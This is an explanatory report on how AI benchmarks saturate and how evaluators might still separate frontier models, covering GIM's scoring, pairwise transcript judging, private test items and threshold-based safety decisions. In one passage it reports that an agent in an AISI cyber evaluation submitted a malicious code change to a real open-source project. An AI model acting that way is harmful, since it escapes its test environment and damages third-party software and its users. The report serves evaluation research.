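A test can distinguish between models for longer if some of its items are too hard for today's best model. One example is the Grounded Integration Measure (GIM), a Meta benchmark of 820 original problems that require several kinds of reasoning at once but little specialist knowledge (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026). In one problem, a historian presents a letter dated 1955 and asks which building hosted the meeting it describes. The letterhead includes a ZIP code, but ZIP codes were not introduced until 1963, so the meeting probably never took place.

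The best evidence that higher scores than the leading models' are possible on GIM's existing problems comes from people who worked with AI. Patel and colleagues gave each of 246 participants 20 random problems, five hours and any tools they wanted, including language models. The 15 best performers had a combined ability of 1.73 on GIM's scale, higher than any model working alone.

That result is uncertain because the team picked the top 15 participants after seeing everyone's scores, and the estimate for that group rests on 231 responses, about 15 per person. Some of the 15 were probably lucky in which problems they got. The average participant scored 0.13, near the middle of the models' scores. Patel and colleagues call the exercise a pilot and don't conclude that people with AI generally beat AI alone.

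GIM gives partial credit, so its version of the two-parameter model predicts a score p between 0 and 1 instead of a pass or a fail:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a(ability − difficulty) + judge's leniency + noise

The judges are five language models. The leniency term matters because their raw scores differed by up to 8.2 percentage points, enough to create or hide a tie if evaluators used different judges. The standard error of a model's ability is

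standard error = σ / √(sum of a²)

where σ is the size of the noise and the sum covers every combination of problem and judge. For most models the resulting 95% interval is about ±0.05, and Patel and colleagues warn against reading much into gaps of less than about 0.1. On a problem with a discrimination of 1, a gap of 0.1 would raise an expected score of 50% to 52.5%.

GIM may not be able to separate the best models this finely, for two reasons. First, the formula for the standard error ignores difficulty, so a set of problems far too easy for a model would give it an equally narrow interval. In the ordinary two-parameter model, easy items add little information and the interval widens. Second, the formula treats the five judges' scores as separate evidence, although the judges grade the same answers and mostly agree. If they agreed perfectly, the correct interval would be about 2.2 times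 as wide, or ±0.11.

A model's ranking also depends on its settings. Changing how long a model thinks before answering moved several model families by 0.6 to 0.9 units, as much as or more than the gap between neighbouring frontier families. The leading models were much closer together on knowledge-heavy problems, including those in biology and chemistry, than on the rest. GIM doesn't test dangerous capabilities, but this pattern suggests that questions about biological knowledge are especially likely to produce ties.

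### Milestones, private items and new versions

Graded milestones give a model credit for getting partway through a task. They let AISI distinguish between models that never finished The Last Ones. GIM takes a similar approach in 528 of its problems, typically with six separately judged criteria. It averages these criteria into one score per problem, so it doesn't count linked successes as independent results. Counting them that way probably made the standard errors on ExploitBench too small. Milestones don't help when every leading model finishes the task, and they are hard to define for a network like Zero Energy, which has no planned route.

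Keeping test items private prevents developers from training on them. GIM kept all 820 of its problems private until it had tested the models, then published 615 and held back 205. If a later model shows much higher ability on the public problems than on the private ones, its developer may have trained on the public set. This check can detect only fairly large effects, because the private problems are a quarter of the full set and so give an uncertainty interval twice as wide. Akhtar and colleagues found no sign that hidden test data delays saturation, though they had few private benchmarks to compare.

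Some tests for people come in several versions, with different questions of equal difficulty, so that nobody can prepare by memorising an earlier one. GIM's balanced public and private sets are similar, since they share a scale and the same formula can score a model on either. But new questions also have to be harder. LiveBench is updated regularly, and its top five models still scored almost the same in Akhtar and colleagues' study.

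Retiring old items saves money but doesn't separate tied models, as Liu and colleagues' results on SWE-bench Verified showed. If the answer keys are correct, items every model fails may separate stronger models later, and items every leading model solves still help rank weaker ones.

METR's experience supports Akhtar and colleagues' advice to plan such changes in advance. METR expanded its suite in January 2026 and described it as nearly saturated the following month.

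### Judging how models solve items they already solve

Evaluators can also get more information from items that the best models already solve. A transcript records what a model wrote and did during a task, and two models may reach the same answer in ways that reveal different levels of ability. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, an October 2026 study by LASR Labs with co-authors from several institutions including AISI, tested whether such differences between transcripts can predict performance on harder items.

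The researchers used past results to simulate saturation. They took seven or eight models from one half-year as references and predicted the abilities of eight models from the next. An item counted as saturated if the three strongest reference models all solved it. The prediction methods received only correct solutions to saturated items. To check the predictions, the researchers used item response theory (IRT) to measure each new model's true ability on the remaining, harder items.

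In the most successful method, a language model compared pairs of transcripts, and the researchers used the reference models' known abilities to turn those comparisons into estimates for the new models. Their baseline gave every new model the average ability of the reference models. The table shows the square roots of the published mean squared errors, which express the typical error in units of ability.

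| Subject | Error of the baseline | Error of pairwise judging | Significantly better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.8 | 0.5 | No |
| Mathematics | 1.1 | 0.6 | No |
| Coding | 1.5 | 0.4 | Yes |
| Cyber | 1.2 | 0.5 | Yes |

Across all four subjects, pairwise judging cut the mean squared error from the baseline's 1.37 to 0.26, a factor of about 5.3. However, the baseline is easy to beat because it assumes new models are no better than those from the previous half-year. A forecast that allowed for the usual rate of progress might have beaten it too.

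The errors are also large compared with the differences between tied models. If the errors for two models are independent, the predicted gap between them in cyber ability has a typical error of about 0.7. A true gap of one unit, which would give the models pass rates of 38% and 62% on a well-matched item, is only about 1.4 times that error. The method could reveal a large hidden difference between two models with perfect scores, but would often miss a moderate one.

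Its worst failure came when the researchers used models from late 2024 to predict the mathematical ability of the first reasoning models in early 2025. The estimates were 2.1 to 3.0 units too low, which in the one-parameter model understates the odds of solving an item by a factor of about 8 to 20. For a safety test, underestimating ability is more dangerous than overestimating it, and this happened just when capabilities jumped. Hiding the reasoning text from the judge roughly halved the mean squared error, but the change was not statistically significant.

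Pairwise judging did not get worse as new models moved further ahead of the references, so the models' greater ability alone doesn't seem to have caused the failure. But in mathematics and science, pairwise judging failed to beat the baseline in four of the ten periods tested.

Access to transcripts is another problem, because developers of closed models often withhold the reasoning. In cyber tasks, removing the models' reasoning from the transcripts raised the mean squared error from 0.20 to 0.75, and removing tool use raised it to 0.79. With the reasoning hidden, pairwise judging still beat the baseline for all six closed models in the study, but the researchers tested those models only on coding.

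The method also needs older models that solved the same items. It wouldn't work for Zero Energy, because GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it and so produced no successful transcripts to compare with the Astra models'. Evaluators can still study the transcripts for other purposes, and AISI's open-source tool Transect helps them follow an agent's work and decide what to examine closely.

### Time, experts and security

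Hard tests take a long time to build and can become obsolete almost at once, as Zero Energy did after five months of work. Each GIM problem took about 11 hours, including writing, checking and two rounds of review. The full set took roughly 9,000 hours, or more than four years of one expert's time, even though the problems need no specialist knowledge to understand. The people who wrote them included mathematicians, software engineers and specialists in law, medicine and finance. Fewer people can write tests of dangerous capabilities, since few know how to defend a company network or work with dangerous viruses.

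Measuring difficulty in human time also takes a lot of skilled work. Timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours, even if everyone succeeded. Expert estimates take less work, but METR found them less accurate than timings.

Evaluators have no good way to calibrate an item that no model or person has solved. It might be slightly too hard for the best model, far too hard, or impossible because of a mistake. GIM reduces the risk of impossible items by having experts write and review reference answers, and AISI did so on The Last Ones by planting a route to the solution. Neither method shows how much better a model must become to succeed. The first success shows that the item is solvable, but it may come too late for the item to give any warning.

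GIM's difficulty estimates come from 53 test configurations, but 35 of these come from just 11 models, each run with several amounts of thinking time. If no configuration solves a hard item well, the item's difficulty will be uncertain, however many times each configuration attempts it.

More realistic tests also need stronger security. On 28 July 2026, AISI discovered that an agent in one of its cyber evaluations had submitted a malicious code change to a real open-source project. AISI had to make security changes before it could resume most evaluations, and the changes took until about 1 October, nine weeks after the discovery. AISI describes them as only the first phase of the work, which occupied several teams and had NCSC's support.

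The incident exposed a conflict between safety and accuracy in test design. Removing internet access makes a test safer, but it may also make a strong model look weaker, or make two models tie because neither can use a tool that would have revealed a difference between them. More capable models make this trade-off harder because evaluators want to test them in more realistic conditions and with their safeguards off.

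### Whether evaluators need to rank models

One view is that evaluators should not spend scarce effort on telling the leading models apart. Many decisions only require knowing whether a model is dangerous enough to need particular precautions. Under the executive order's process, for example, a model is either covered or not. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Buhl, Korbak and colleagues, 2024) sets out a similar yes-or-no argument for cyber risk, in which a developer tries to show that risk is acceptable because its model lacks the ability to cause serious harm.

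A test for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold should have items near that threshold, even if they are easy for the best models. Suppose a test has 50 items whose difficulty is at the threshold. In the one-parameter model, an AI model right at the threshold would solve 25 of them on average. One 3 units above it would solve about 48, and one 5 units above would solve nearly all 50. The test would provide convincing evidence that the two stronger models are above the threshold, but it would be poor at ranking them.

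The argument for finer measurement is that most safety policies have more than one threshold. A developer whose model has passed the lower threshold must show that the model has not reached the next, and a saturated test can't show this. If the next threshold were 6 units above the first, the same two models would succeed on about 2 and 13 of 50 items at that difficulty. These results would suggest that neither model had reached the higher threshold, but that the second was much closer to it. Items hard enough to rule out the next threshold therefore also separate the models.

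Such a result would still depend on how well the evaluators had drawn out the models' abilities, because a model that fails a task may still be capable of it. The test items would also have to resemble the real danger, since a precise ranking on poorly chosen tasks could be less useful than a rough answer on realistic ones. Barnett and Thiergart note that evaluators can statistically predict performance on tasks drawn from the same set as those in a test, but that it is unclear how far a capability shown in one context carries over to another.

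Institutes also need finer measurement to track progress. A series of yes-or-no results shows when models cross a threshold but gives little warning beforehand, as when Zero Energy went from no solves to all solves. Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones also depend on comparing abilities, as does a developer's argument that releasing a new model adds no risk because an equally capable one is already public.

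If every leading model crosses the government's classified threshold, the "covered" label won't help officials decide which one to examine first. DiMolfetta's report that the NSA wants access to all models suggests that the agency may not want to rely on the threshold alone. It is not publicly known whether its benchmarks can distinguish between models above that threshold.
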